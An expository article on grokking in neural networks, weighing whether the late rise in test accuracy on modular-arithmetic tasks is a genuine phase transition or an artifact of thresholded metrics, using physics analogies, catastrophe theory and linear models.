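# Is the jump in a network's test accuracy a real discontinuity or an effect of the metric?

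## The late jump in test accuracy and two ways to read it

Grokking is a rise in a neural network's accuracy on new examples that comes long after the network fits its training data. At first, the network scores almost perfectly on the training data but does little better than guessing on other data. Its accuracy on other data rises only after further training, which often lasts many times as long as the fit took. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported the effect in small networks trained on arithmetic.

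Researchers disagree about how to interpret the late rise in test accuracy. Some think the network switches from one kind of solution to another at that point. Others think the network changes gradually throughout training and only the score changes abruptly. The answer matters for forecasting. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that if an ability can appear after a little more training, tests of a half-trained network offer limited assurance about the finished one.

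### Weights, loss and margin

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. For each input, it computes a score for every possible answer, and the answer with the highest score counts as its reply. Researchers use some of the available examples, the training set, to adjust the weights. They use the rest, the test set, only to measure how well the network handles examples it wasn't trained on.

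*Test accuracy* is the share of test examples on which the network gives the correct answer its highest score. The *margin* on an example is the correct answer's score minus the highest score of any wrong answer, so the network is right when the margin is positive. If the correct answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 7, the margin is −2 and the network is wrong.

A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The *loss* on an example is a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct answer. *Test loss* is the average loss over the test set, and it varies continuously with the probabilities. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 113 possible answers has a loss of ln 113, about 4.7. A network that puts nearly all its probability on wrong answers has a much higher loss, even if its accuracy is no worse than guessing.

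Training lowers the loss on the training set in small steps. At each step a program computes the gradient, which gives for every weight w the rate at which the training loss L would rise if that weight grew. The program then moves each weight a little way in the opposite direction:

w → w − η · ∂L/∂w

The learning rate η sets the step size. The optimisers in grokking experiments, Adam and its variant AdamW, also rescale the step for each weight using recent gradients.

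*Weight decay* steadily shrinks the weights towards zero. In AdamW, each weight loses a fraction ηλ of its value at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, which are common settings in these experiments, a weight with zero gradient would halve in about 700 steps. Weights therefore stay large only if the gradient of the training loss keeps offsetting the decay.

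The *loss landscape* is the training loss treated as a height over the space of all the weights, with one horizontal dimension per weight. Training moves the network across this surface, mostly downhill. Test loss forms a second surface over the same space, which training does not use. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attributed grokking to a mismatch between the two surfaces. Plotted against the overall size of the weights, training loss is typically L-shaped and test loss U-shaped. A network on the flat part of the L can therefore fit its training data perfectly while its weights are still far from the size that minimizes test loss.

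### The standard experiment

The usual task is modular arithmetic, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. In addition modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0, so 60 + 70 gives 17. The 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums form a square table. The experimenter trains a network on part of the table and tests it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about size or order, so it can learn about the numbers only from the equations.

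Power and colleagues built tables of this kind for a range of operations, including addition, subtraction and division modulo 97 and the composition of permutations. They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols. Their best-known run used division, with half the table as the training set. Accuracy on that half was close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. On the other half, a blind guess among the 97 answers would be right about 1% of the time. The network showed very little sign of generalisation there until step 100,000, and its accuracy was not close to perfect until around step 1,000,000.

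The rise in test accuracy is certainly late, but how steep it looks depends partly on how the time axis is drawn. Steps 100,000 to 1,000,000 make up nine tenths of the run. On a logarithmic axis, which gives every tenfold increase the same width, they take up only a third of the distance from step 1,000 to the end.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the addition version with 113 as the prime. They put 30% of the table, about 3,830 sums, into the training set and tested on the other 8,940 or so. They trained a one-layer transformer for 40,000 steps, using the whole training set at every step, with a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1. Training accuracy quickly reached 100% while test accuracy stayed low and test loss stayed high. After around 10,000 steps, test accuracy rose to nearly 100%, and the same thing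 happened from five different random starting points.

A network of this size can get a perfect score on the training set by storing the answers, without learning the rule of addition. Power and colleagues checked this by giving up to 3,000 of the training equations answers taken from other equations. Every network still reached 100% training accuracy, in roughly the same time as before. Memorisation alone could therefore explain the early part of a grokking run, but it can't explain the late rise in test accuracy, because the test sums were not in the training set.

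The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. For one table of permutations, Power and colleagues found that when the training set held near 25 to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of data raised the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50%. Compounded over five points, the wait becomes five to eight times as long. The time to fit the training set hardly changed. When the training set holds a large share of the table, the delay shrinks and the training and test curves stay close together. For the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalised within the allotted steps, even with 95% of the table in the training set.

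Optimiser settings affect the timing of the jump just as strongly. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained a two-layer transformer with about 290,000 weights on addition modulo 97, using half of the addition table as training data and a weight decay of 1. Test accuracy reached 90% at about step 2,900. With a lower learning rate, weaker weight decay and a third layer, grokking occurred around step 570,000.

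Whether weight decay is necessary is less clear. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without weight decay or similar regularisation, and Xu's control runs without weight decay did not grok either. But Power and colleagues saw grokking in a division run without weight decay, which they had left out to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. That run lasted a million steps, compared with 40,000 for Nanda and colleagues and at most 200,000 for Xu's main experiments, so the results may not conflict.

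The cleanest cases of grokking come from arithmetic tables, though Liu and colleagues also induced it on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. There is no strict cut-off for what counts as grokking. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), researchers tend to call a run more "grokking-like" when good test performance lags further behind good training performance, when the fit to the training set is nearly perfect, and when test performance jumps more abruptly, "at least under a particular metric such as accuracy". The dispute is over whether the abruptness depends on that choice of metric.

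### The two readings

On the first reading, the jump in test accuracy marks a change in the network from relying on stored answers to relying on a general rule. This change can be abrupt even though each training step is small, just as water cools gradually but freezes at a particular temperature. Several groups take the comparison literally and call the change a phase transition, meaning one that becomes mathematically singular as the system is made infinitely large.

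*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) regards a theory by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel as the strongest justification for calling the jump a phase transition. In that theory, the network has two competing stable states, one for memorisation and one for the rule, and it jumps when the second becomes more stable than the first. Supporters of a transition disagree about its type, and *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) finds that their accounts do not converge. It also cites work that compares grokking to the slow relaxation of glass and rejects the label of phase transition.

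On the second reading, the network's weights and its representations, the internal patterns by which it encodes its inputs, change smoothly throughout training. The jump would then come from using a single number, test accuracy, to summarise that change. Nanda and colleagues defend a version of this. They worked out how their trained networks add, and concluded that this method develops gradually in the weights before the memorised material fades. They still divide training into three phases, but regard the phases as continuous.

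Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) go further in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*. They produced grokking in linear networks on linear tasks, a setting that can be solved with exact formulas, and argued that the sharp rise in accuracy there can be "simply an artifact of the accuracy measure". A network may still slowly form a useful mechanism, even if the accuracy curve is misleading about when it forms.

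Both sides accept the accuracy curves, and neither thinks the weights jump, since each training step is small. They disagree about whether the state of the whole network changes sharply in a way that does not depend on the choice of metric.

There is a similar dispute about network size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Critics replied that much of the suddenness comes from all-or-nothing scoring, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. That dispute concerns comparisons between separately trained networks. The jump discussed here happens while a single network trains, so researchers can examine its weights at each stage.

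### One number for hundreds of thousands

Suppose thirty pupils are preparing for an exam with a pass mark of 50. Their practice scores start between 38 and 42, and each pupil gains one mark a week. For the first seven weeks, nobody passes. Between week 8 and week 12, the pass rate goes from zero to 100%, although no pupil improves suddenly.

Now suppose all thirty pupils start at 30 marks, and each day a different pupil learns a method that raises their score to 60 overnight. The class average rises steadily, by one mark a day for thirty days, even though each pupil's score jumps in a single night.

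Test accuracy resembles the pass rate and test loss resembles the average. Both are scalar metrics, which means each reduces a network of some 300,000 weights to a single number and discards nearly everything else about it. They can also move differently. In the division run of Power and colleagues, test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 and then fell, while test accuracy hardly moved for most of that time. Accuracy alone would have suggested that the network was idle, even while the rising loss suggested that it was getting steadily worse.

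We can answer this question for the pupils by looking at their individual marks. A network has no such list, so researchers have to choose which internal quantities to track. Barez and colleagues note that internal and behavioural transitions can happen at different times and differ in abruptness. They therefore use "phase transition" much more broadly than physicists do, for any qualitative shift, without assuming that anything changes discontinuously.

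## What a discontinuity could mean in a trained network

Taken literally, the question of whether a network jumps during training is easy to answer, and the answer settles nothing. Each training step moves the weights by a bounded amount. At a learning rate of 0.001, for example, Adam typically moves a weight by about 0.001 or less. If an experimenter makes the steps of plain gradient descent smaller and takes more of them to compensate, the path of the weights approaches a continuous curve that obeys

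dw/dt = −∇L(w)

Here w stands for all the weights, ∇L for their gradients, and t for the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The weights change continuously along this curve. The network's scores, probabilities and test loss depend continuously on the weights, so they also change continuously.

Test accuracy, by contrast, can change only in jumps. With n test examples, its only possible values are 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. The addition experiment of Nanda and colleagues had about 8,940 test sums, so the smallest possible change was about 0.011 percentage points. Accuracy also changes in jumps when a network improves steadily throughout training. Because all such training combines continuous weights with discontinuous accuracy, this combination doesn't distinguish grokking from ordinary learning.

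Real training steps have a finite size, so the weights can leave a valley in which the continuous curve would have stayed. On a bowl-shaped stretch of the loss landscape with curvature h, one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the bottom by |1 − ηh|. If ηh is greater than 2, the distance grows with every step. At a learning rate of 0.001, this happens when the curvature is above 2,000. A researcher who suspects such an effect can halve the learning rate, double the number of steps and check whether the rise in accuracy keeps its shape.

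A smaller complication is that many networks pass their intermediate values through ReLU, a function that returns zero for a negative input and leaves a positive input unchanged. Its slope switches from 0 to 1 at zero, so the gradient can change abruptly even when the weights change only slightly. The path of the weights may then change direction sharply, but it remains continuous.

### Five meanings worth arguing about

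People who call the late rise in accuracy a transition usually mean something stronger than any of this. They may mean any of at least five claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

The weakest claim is that the change takes much less time than the plateau before it. To support it, a researcher needs a curve and must state the quantity measured, the time axis, and the thresholds that mark the start and end of the rise. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, that moving the accuracy threshold from 95% to 99% can change the reported delay. The claim arguably fails for the best-known run of Power and colleagues, because the climb to near-perfect accuracy took about nine times as long as the plateau.

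A stronger claim is that the network's current state loses its stability. A state is stable if training brings the network back to it after a small push. The memorising network might sit in such a state, with the gradient of the training loss balancing the weight decay, until the state disappears and training moves the network to a different one. Researchers can look for this by nudging the weights before the jump and measuring whether and how quickly they return. A plateau in accuracy isn't enough to show that the state was stable, because accuracy also plateaus while the weights are still moving through a nearly flat region of the loss.

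Physicists define a discontinuity more strictly, by what happens as a system grows. Imagine N small magnets that each point up or down, in an outside field of strength h. If each magnet responds to the field independently, their average direction is tanh(h) in suitable units, where tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. If the magnets are locked together so that they always point the same way, the average is tanh(Nh). Both curves are smooth for every finite N. But the independent magnets make most of their change between h = −1 and h = 1 however many there are, while a thousand locked magnets make most of theirs between h = −0.001 and h = 0.001. As N grows, the locked curve approaches a vertical step, which is a singularity in the large-size limit. The independent magnets show only a *crossover*, because their curve doesn't get steeper. A single steep curve can't distinguish the two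 cases, so the evidence has to come from systems of several sizes.

*Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a review by a condensed-matter physicist, distinguishes types of phase transition in this strict sense by what jumps. At a first-order transition, such as the boiling of water, quantities like density and entropy jump. At a continuous transition, the order parameter grows continuously from zero, but its rate of change may jump and other quantities, such as the specific heat, may approach infinity. The usual example is a magnet that loses its magnetisation as it warms.

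A discontinuity may instead mean that two distinct states can exist under the same conditions, with a barrier between them. The evidence for this would be that a network's state depends on its history. Two networks with identical settings but different pasts would stay in different states. If an experimenter raised a setting and then lowered it, the network would switch states at one value on the way up and at another on the way down, a lag called *hysteresis*. The experimenter would also have to show that a barrier separates the states, because two networks can have very different weights and still be joined by a path along which the loss stays low.

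The last meaning is a switch of algorithm, in which the network goes from looking up stored answers to calculating them. The shape of an accuracy curve, or of any other curve, can't establish that this happened. As evidence, Zhao asks for a feature or circuit inside the network that predicts the ability, an intervention that removes the ability by disabling that part, another that restores the ability, and a simplified mathematical model that predicts the threshold. The switch need not be sudden, because a network could use both methods for thousands of steps while calculation gradually contributes more to its output.

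In physics, a sudden jump and a new kind of behaviour can occur separately. McKenzie points out that water's density jumps when it boils, even though liquid and gas don't differ in kind. At high enough pressure, the liquid can become gas with every property changing smoothly. In glasses, by contrast, a new kind of behaviour appears through a smooth crossover. How sharply a network's curve rises therefore doesn't establish whether a new mechanism has formed.

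### A smooth surface with a real jump

Defenders of the smooth reading sometimes rely on the fact that the loss landscape is smooth. A short calculation shows why this isn't enough. Picture a ball rolling with heavy friction on a curve whose height at position x is

V(x) = x⁴/4 − ax²/2 − bx

An experimenter controls the numbers a and b. The ball comes to rest at the bottom of a valley, where the slope V′(x) = x³ − ax − b is zero and the curve rises on both sides.

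Set a = 3 and b = 0. The curve then has two equally deep valleys, at x ≈ −1.73 and x ≈ 1.73, and between them a hump that rises 2.25 above their floors. Put the ball in the left valley and raise b slowly, which tilts the curve down towards the right. At b = 1 the ball rests at about −1.53, and at b = 1.9 at about −1.18. Meanwhile the top of the hump moves towards it and has reached about −0.81. At b = 2 the slope factorises:

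x³ − 3x − 2 = (x + 1)²(x − 2)

The valley and the hump have met at x = −1 and cancelled each other out, so the ball rolls into the only valley left, at x = 2. Any rise in b past 2, however small, moves the resting state from −1 to 2, even though V varies smoothly with x, a and b. Mathematicians call this a fold.

If we lower b again, the ball stays in the right-hand valley until b = −2, when that valley vanishes at x = 1 and the ball drops to x = −2. For any b between −2 and 2, the ball's position depends on where it came from.

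The right-hand valley becomes the deeper one as soon as b is above zero, but a ball that can only roll downhill stays where it is until b = 2. If random shaking can carry the ball over the hump, then given enough time it will spend most of its time in the deeper valley, so its usual position switches near b = 0. The same surface therefore produces a jump at b = 2 through loss of stability and another at b = 0 through competition between coexisting states. Zhao sketches this competition for grokking, in the spirit of the theory of Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel: an effective landscape changes smoothly during training, and at a critical moment its lowest point switches from a memorising valley to a generalising one. Zhao's sketch is schematic and is not derived from any particular network.

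Whether the ball jumps as b changes depends on a. With a = −3, the curve has a single valley, and raising b from −2 to 2 moves the ball smoothly from about −0.60 to about 0.60. An experimenter can therefore avoid the jump by changing a as well as b. With a = 3 and b = −3, the ball rests at about −2.10. If the experimenter lowers a to −3, raises b to 3, and then raises a back to 3, the ball reaches about 2.10 without jumping, much as the liquid can become a gas without boiling.

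The example comes from catastrophe theory, which the mathematician René Thom developed in the 1960s and 1970s to classify how smoothly changing conditions can cause sudden changes of state. It shows that a real transition can occur in a smooth landscape, but not that grokking is a fold, since a landscape with hundreds of thousands of dimensions may have no comparable valleys where training takes place.

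### Training time and control parameters

The ball jumped because someone changed b. In an ordinary training run, the share of data in the training set, the weight decay and the architecture stay fixed, and only the step count increases. Physicists define phase transitions in terms of *control parameters*, which the experimenter sets from outside, and time is not one of them. Clean water at −5 °C can remain liquid for hours and then freeze within seconds. That freezing is an event in time, while the phase transition is the change in water's stable form from liquid to ice as the temperature drops below 0 °C.

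With b fixed just above 2, the ball's position over time can look much like the accuracy curve in grokking, with a long plateau and then a sudden rise. Suppose the ball starts at x = −2 and moves at a speed equal to the downhill slope. It slows almost to a halt near x = −1, where there would be a valley if b were slightly smaller, and takes about π/√(3(b − 2)) units of time to get past. That is about 18 units for b = 2.01 and 181 for b = 2.0001. It then moves from −0.5 to 1.9 in about one unit. No state loses its stability during this run, because there is no valley near −1 when b is above 2. The plateau is evidence of a transition at a nearby value of b, but finding that transition requires varying b.

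In principle, the control parameter for a transition could be a quantity inside the network that changes slowly during training. The overall size of the weights is a candidate, since weight decay can shrink it slowly while other features of the network adjust quickly. A jump during training would then also be a transition caused by the change in that quantity. To show this, a researcher would have to hold the quantity constant and find that the jump no longer occurs.

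Zhao therefore considers a claim of sudden ability incomplete unless it specifies the sequence of models, the distribution of tasks and the metric. The sequence could be successive steps of one training run, or separate networks that differ in size or in the diversity of their data. A steep curve along one of these axes is little evidence of a steep curve along another. For instance, Power and colleagues measured both how accuracy changes during a run and how the delay depends on the amount of data, and either relationship could be sharp without the other.

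### A threshold that depends on how long one waits

Time can also mislead researchers who do vary a control parameter. When a liquid cools without crystallising, its molecules take longer and longer to rearrange. Below a certain temperature the rearrangement is too slow to observe, and the liquid has become a glass. Berthier, Ozawa and Scalliet (2019), in *Configurational entropy of glass-forming liquids*, point out that this temperature is lower when the measurement lasts longer. They conclude that the laboratory glass transition is not a genuine phase transition, since "it is not defined independently of the observer".

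The same can happen with the smallest share of data at which a network groks. Power and colleagues gave each run a fixed number of steps, so a network that failed to generalise might have done so later. If each percentage point of data removed increases the number of steps needed to generalise by 40 to 50%, as in their permutation runs, doubling the length of the runs would lower the apparent threshold by about two percentage points. A true threshold would stop moving as the runs got longer. Without longer runs, a sharp line between networks that generalise and networks that don't may only reflect when the experimenter stopped training.

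A threshold that depends on the observer may still reflect a real transition. Berthier and colleagues compare two simulated liquids, one of which flows a trillion times more slowly than the other, though their particle arrangements look much the same to the naked eye. The liquids differ in how many distinct arrangements are available to them. Some theories predict that this number collapses at a temperature below the laboratory glass transition, and that the collapse is a true phase transition. Berthier and colleagues consider this a valid but unproven hypothesis. Similarly, a network that shows a featureless plateau, or a threshold that keeps moving, may still undergo a sharp change in some quantity that nobody has measured yet.

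### Whether finite systems have phase transitions at all

The strict definition of a phase transition refers to an infinitely large system, but a kettle of water has a finite number of molecules. Mainwood (2005), in *Phase Transitions in Finite Systems*, calls it an apparent paradox that all successful theories of phase transitions require an infinite system even though the transitions clearly occur in finite ones. The same difficulty arises in asking whether a network with 300,000 weights has a phase transition.

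It arises from a theorem that *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops* (Batterman, 2004) sets out for a magnet made of N units. Physicists calculate the magnet's large-scale properties from a sum of 2ᴺ positive exponentials, one for each possible arrangement of the units. A finite sum of positive exponentials has no kinks or gaps, and neither does its logarithm, from which the magnetisation follows. So no finite magnet can have a singularity, however large. For the locked magnets above, only two arrangements are possible, so the sum is e^(Nh) + e^(−Nh) and the result is the smooth curve tanh(Nh).

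In 2001 the philosopher Craig Callender responded that the definition is flawed. In Batterman's account, Callender accepts the infinite system as a useful approximation but denies that a jump in the equations of thermodynamics must correspond to a singularity in the theory of the molecules. Real transitions would then be smooth changes that come close to a singularity. If Callender is right, smooth curves at any finite network size don't rule out calling the change a transition.

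Batterman rejects this: "Smooth curves are smooth no matter how sharp they appear." In his view, the world contains real physical discontinuities, and only a singularity can represent them faithfully. His example is a dripping tap, where one mass of water becomes two. In the equations of fluid flow, the neck of the drop shrinks to nothing in a finite time. Near the break, the shape of the neck hardly depends on how the drop formed, except with some combinations of fluids. A critic could answer that the number of drops is a coarse summary which, like test accuracy, can change only by whole units. Batterman acknowledges that there is no discontinuity at the level of molecules, but argues that the large-scale description doesn't need to include them, because the flow after the break quickly stops depending on the microscopic details.

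Batterman's other argument concerns the order in which one takes limits. Suppose the locked magnets are in a weak upward field. If the field fades to zero while N is fixed, their average direction also fades to zero, but if N goes to infinity before the field fades, the average stays at 1. He makes the same point about temperature in a real magnet, where a singularity appears at the critical temperature only if one takes the infinite limit first. Since the results differ in kind, he thinks it is wrong to call the finite case an approximation to the infinite one. But he presses this argument only for critical points, where continuous transitions occur. For first-order transitions, he allows that one may be able to say how a finite system approximates a singularity. His objection therefore has less force against accounts of grokking that treat it as a first-order transition.

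Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, takes a position between the two. He defines emergent behaviour as novel and robust compared with some reference class, such as the system's parts or smaller versions of it. He agrees that the strong form, which has a true singularity, appears only in the infinite limit and can't be derived without it. But he also finds a weaker, "still vivid" form at finite N, and holds that only this form is physically real. He thinks a singular limit is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence.

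Others have since argued similarly. The philosopher James Fraser attributes to Butterfield, John Norton, and Callender and Tarun Menon the view that the infinite limit works because infinite systems share the relevant features with large finite ones. In *Ch-ch-changes philosophical questions raised by phase transitions*, Callender grants that infinite systems and their singularities are a central tool of the modern theory of critical points, but maintains that the transitions can still be explained by the behaviour of the parts.

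The dispute makes little difference to experiments on networks, because both sides would look at the same evidence, which comes from training networks of several sizes. A candidate transition passes Zhao's test if its curve is smooth at every finite size and approaches a sharp change as the size grows. If it passes, Callender and Butterfield could call the finite network's change a transition, while Batterman could say that the word gets its meaning from the infinite limit.

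"Size" is harder to define for a trained network than for a magnet, where it is the number of units. Zhao notes that grokking experiments usually have no built-in limit of infinite size. An experimenter could increase the network's width, the number of training examples, the modulus of the addition table, or some combination of these, and the change in test accuracy might sharpen for some choices but not others. Anyone who claims that grokking is a phase transition has to specify which of these quantities goes to infinity and what happens to the others.

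### What to measure in place of accuracy

Several of these tests need an *order parameter*, a quantity that is small in one regime and large in the other. For the magnets, this is their average direction. Test accuracy qualifies because it is low before the jump and high afterwards, but Zhao argues that an order parameter is most convincing when it is not the metric being explained. The transition may be a property of the test if only test accuracy changes, so a change in a measurement of the network's internals, especially before accuracy moves, gives more reason to think that something happened in the network.

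Zhao's candidate order parameters include how closely the network's internal patterns match the wave-like patterns useful for modular addition, and how many independent directions its representations effectively use. Another is a causal score for an identified circuit, a group of parts that together carry out one computation. Zhao also wants the order parameter to track a mechanism that people can understand, and wants experimenters to check whether its transition becomes sharper or more stable as they vary the data, width, regularisation or computing budget. In modular addition, unlike in most other tasks, researchers know the correct mathematical structure in advance and can look for it.

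Internal scores are worth checking, but they can make a gradual change look sudden just as accuracy can, because each is also a scalar metric with its own formula and sometimes its own threshold. A researcher who tries fifty internal quantities on one run will also probably find one that rises steeply near the jump, so the researcher needs to choose the quantity before the run or confirm that it shows the same pattern in new runs.

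## How accuracy turns gradual change into a jump

Test accuracy depends only on whether each test example's margin is positive. If an example's margin rises from −5 to −0.1, accuracy doesn't change. If it rises another 0.2, to 0.1, the example counts as correct. The accuracy curve is steep when many examples' margins become positive at about the same time.

### The rate at which accuracy rises

Suppose the test set is so large that the margins form a smooth distribution. Write f(0) for the density of examples at zero margin, meaning the share of the test set per unit of margin at that point. Write v for the average speed, in units of margin per training step, at which margins near zero are rising. The examples that become correct during one step are those that began it less than v below zero, and they make up a share f(0) · v of the test set. Accuracy A therefore rises at the rate

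dA/dt = f(0) · v

If margins follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and their mean μ rises steadily from −1 to 1 over 10,000 steps (0.0002 per step), accuracy passes 10% when μ = −1.28s and 90% when μ = 1.28s. The mean travels 2.56s between those points, which takes about 12,800 × s steps.

With s = 0.5, accuracy takes about 6,400 steps, most of the run, to rise from 10% to 90%. With s = 0.1, the same rise takes about 1,280 steps. Accuracy stays below 1% until about step 3,800, passes 10% at about step 4,360 and reaches 90% by step 5,640. The second curve looks like a plateau followed by a jump, although the margins move at the same constant speed in both cases.

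Test loss does not jump in the second case. If there are only two possible answers, the loss on an example with margin m is ln(1 + e^(−m)), so average loss falls from about 1.31 to 0.31 over the run. About 0.13 of that fall, or roughly an eighth, happens during the 1,280 steps in which accuracy rises sharply, and those steps make up an eighth of the run.

In the formula, a steep rise can come from a high speed v, which belongs to the training dynamics, or from a large f(0), the factor by which accuracy magnifies that speed. Both can produce the same accuracy curve. If s is 0.5 but the mean moves five times faster while it crosses the zone from −0.64 to 0.64, accuracy also goes from 10% to 90% in 1,280 steps, along the same curve. A researcher who saves the margins at regular intervals can tell the cases apart by checking whether v rises sharply during the jump or stays constant.

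The split depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the network's answers unchanged but doubles v and halves f(0). Weight decay may change the scale during training, so the margins need to be divided by some measure of their size before comparing speeds. The density also depends on the network and the task, which determine how closely the margins bunch together, so it isn't purely a property of the metric. In modular addition, one rule covers the whole table, so the margins of the test sums might well cross zero almost together. Margins on a test set that mixes easy and hard questions would probably cross more gradually.

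A logarithmic time axis, like the one used to plot the division run of Power and colleagues, also makes a late rise look more sudden. On such an axis, the curve's slope at step t is t times its rise per step, so the same rise per step looks a hundred times steeper at step 100,000 than at step 1,000.

### Answers with several parts

Some tests give credit only if every part of a long answer is right. If an answer has 30 parts and the network gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p³⁰. That is 0.04 at p = 0.90, 0.21 at p = 0.95 and 0.74 at p = 0.99. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes the same pattern for chains of reasoning, where the score stays near zero until each step is highly reliable, and longer chains produce sharper apparent thresholds.

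*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that a pass-or-fail metric can jump even when the underlying score changes only slightly from one model to the next. It also proves that if the error on each part shrinks in proportion to 1/scale^α, an all-or-nothing test with k parts raises the scale at which the apparent threshold occurs by a factor of k^(1/α). With α = 0.5, a five-part answer would need a scale about 25 times larger than a one-part answer.

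This compounding can't explain grokking in the standard experiment, where the answer is a single symbol. Only the cut-off at zero margin can turn gradual change into a jump there. Compounding matters more in the dispute over language models, whose answers contain many symbols.

### A model that groks with nothing to discover

Levi and colleagues built a case where they could calculate the whole effect. A "teacher" multiplies each of its d inputs by a separate, fixed random number and adds up the results. A "student" of the same form starts with different numbers and learns by gradient descent to reproduce the teacher's outputs on N training examples with random inputs. The student has no inner layers in which a mechanism could form. Its outputs are continuous, so Levi and colleagues had to choose a cutoff for a correct answer. They counted an answer as correct if its squared error was below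 a tolerance ε.

Test loss in this model is the squared distance between the student's numbers and the teacher's. Training loss measures the same difference, but weights each direction by how much the training inputs vary along it. When N is not much larger than d, the training inputs hardly vary in some directions. Errors in those directions barely raise the training loss, so gradient descent corrects them slowly, and they keep the test loss high.

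The ratio λ = d/N controls how large this effect is. If λ is below 1, then late in training both losses shrink in proportion to exp(−4η(1 − √λ)²t), leaving aside a slowly changing factor, where η is the learning rate and t the number of steps. Test loss stays higher than training loss by a factor of 1/(1 − √λ)². Accuracy on either set is erf(√(ε/2L)), where L is the loss on that set and erf is an S-shaped function, and it reaches about 95% when L has fallen to ε/4. Test accuracy arrives later simply because test loss has further to fall. For small ε, the delay is

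ln(1/(1 − √λ)) / (2η(1 − √λ)²)

With η = 0.01, this comes to about 40 steps at λ = 0.1 and about 56,000 steps at λ = 0.9, where test loss is about 380 times as high as training loss.

Levi and colleagues trained students with 1,000 inputs, and the exact theory matched the measured curves without any fitted parameters. A version of the theory also approximated a two-layer network with a nonlinear middle layer of 200 units well. They concluded that at the moment of the jump "nothing particularly interesting is happening". One can check this by changing ε, which moves the jump to another time without altering any weights in the training run.

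The model has a true singularity as the amount of data varies, even though the jump in accuracy during training reflects no sudden change in the network. In the limit of very many inputs and examples, test loss eventually falls to zero if λ is below 1, and levels off at a fraction 1 − 1/λ of its starting value if λ is above 1. The delay grows without limit as λ approaches 1 from below.

Levi and colleagues proved that a late jump doesn't require a change of strategy, but it is much less certain how far this result applies to modular arithmetic. They acknowledge that accuracy is not an explicit function of loss in more general settings. The experimenter also chooses their tolerance, whereas zero margin is the point at which the network's answer changes. Without weight decay, test loss in the linear model can only fall, at a rate of 4η times the training loss. In the division run of Power and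 colleagues, test loss rose until about step 100,000, which the linear model can't reproduce.

### Measuring how sharp the rise is

Accuracy can rise gradually even after a long delay. In the linear model, accuracy goes from 10% to 90% while the loss falls about 170-fold. At λ = 0.9 and small ε, this rise takes roughly 49,000 steps, nearly as long as the delay.

Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, measured delay and steepness separately. They fitted the same S-curve to the training and test accuracy of each run:

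A(t) = a · erf(k(t − t*)) + b

The numbers a and b set the height of the curve and its starting level, t* is the midpoint of the rise, and k is its steepness. From the two fits, they computed the relative delay, which is the gap between the midpoints divided by the training midpoint. They also computed the test curve's steepness, both alone and as a multiple of the training curve's.

Bell-shaped margins moving at constant speed would produce exactly this S-curve, with k = v/(s√2), where v is their speed and s is their spread. The fit therefore gives only the ratio of speed to spread, so we can't tell from a good fit whether a steep rise comes from fast margins or from tightly bunched ones.

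Miller and colleagues applied the method to the linear model and to a two-layer network that had to report whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones. They lengthened the network's delay by adding random, irrelevant bits to the input, a technique from *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023). In both models, the rise was more gradual when the relative delay was longer, on both measures of steepness.

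For the linear model, they explain this by the chain rule. The relation between accuracy and loss is nearly the same for every run at the moment of the jump, but the loss is falling more slowly in the runs that jump later. For the bit-counting network, they only conjecture that a slow pressure towards simpler solutions takes over when the delay is long.

The linear half of this result uses a questionable range of λ. Miller and colleagues varied λ from 1.003 to 1.1. In that range, the exact solution's test loss levels off far above their tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰, so test accuracy would never rise. Their curves come from a late-time approximation that omits this floor. The approximation gives similar curves for λ slightly below 1, so the trend probably holds there.

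The rise in the bit-counting network became slower as the wait became longer. This is some evidence against a simple picture in which the network waits and then switches at a fixed speed. The rolling-ball example fits that picture, since the final slide took about one unit of time however long the ball had lingered. The bit-counting result fits a gradual drift across a threshold better, but it comes from one task and one small network, and no one has shown that modular addition behaves the same way.

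### The argument about language models

The best-known form of the argument concerns models of different sizes. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo try to explain the sudden abilities that Wei and colleagues had catalogued. They observe that a language model's loss per token (a short piece of text, such as a digit) falls smoothly as a power of the number of weights. The probability p of getting one token right then rises smoothly too. But the probability of getting all L digits of a sum right is about p^L, which stays near zero and then rises steeply when plotted against the logarithm of model size.

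They proposed replacing accuracy with token edit distance, the number of tokens to insert, delete or change to turn the model's output into the correct answer. Its expected value is about L(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises. If the metric caused the sudden jump in ability, the jump should disappear under this measure.

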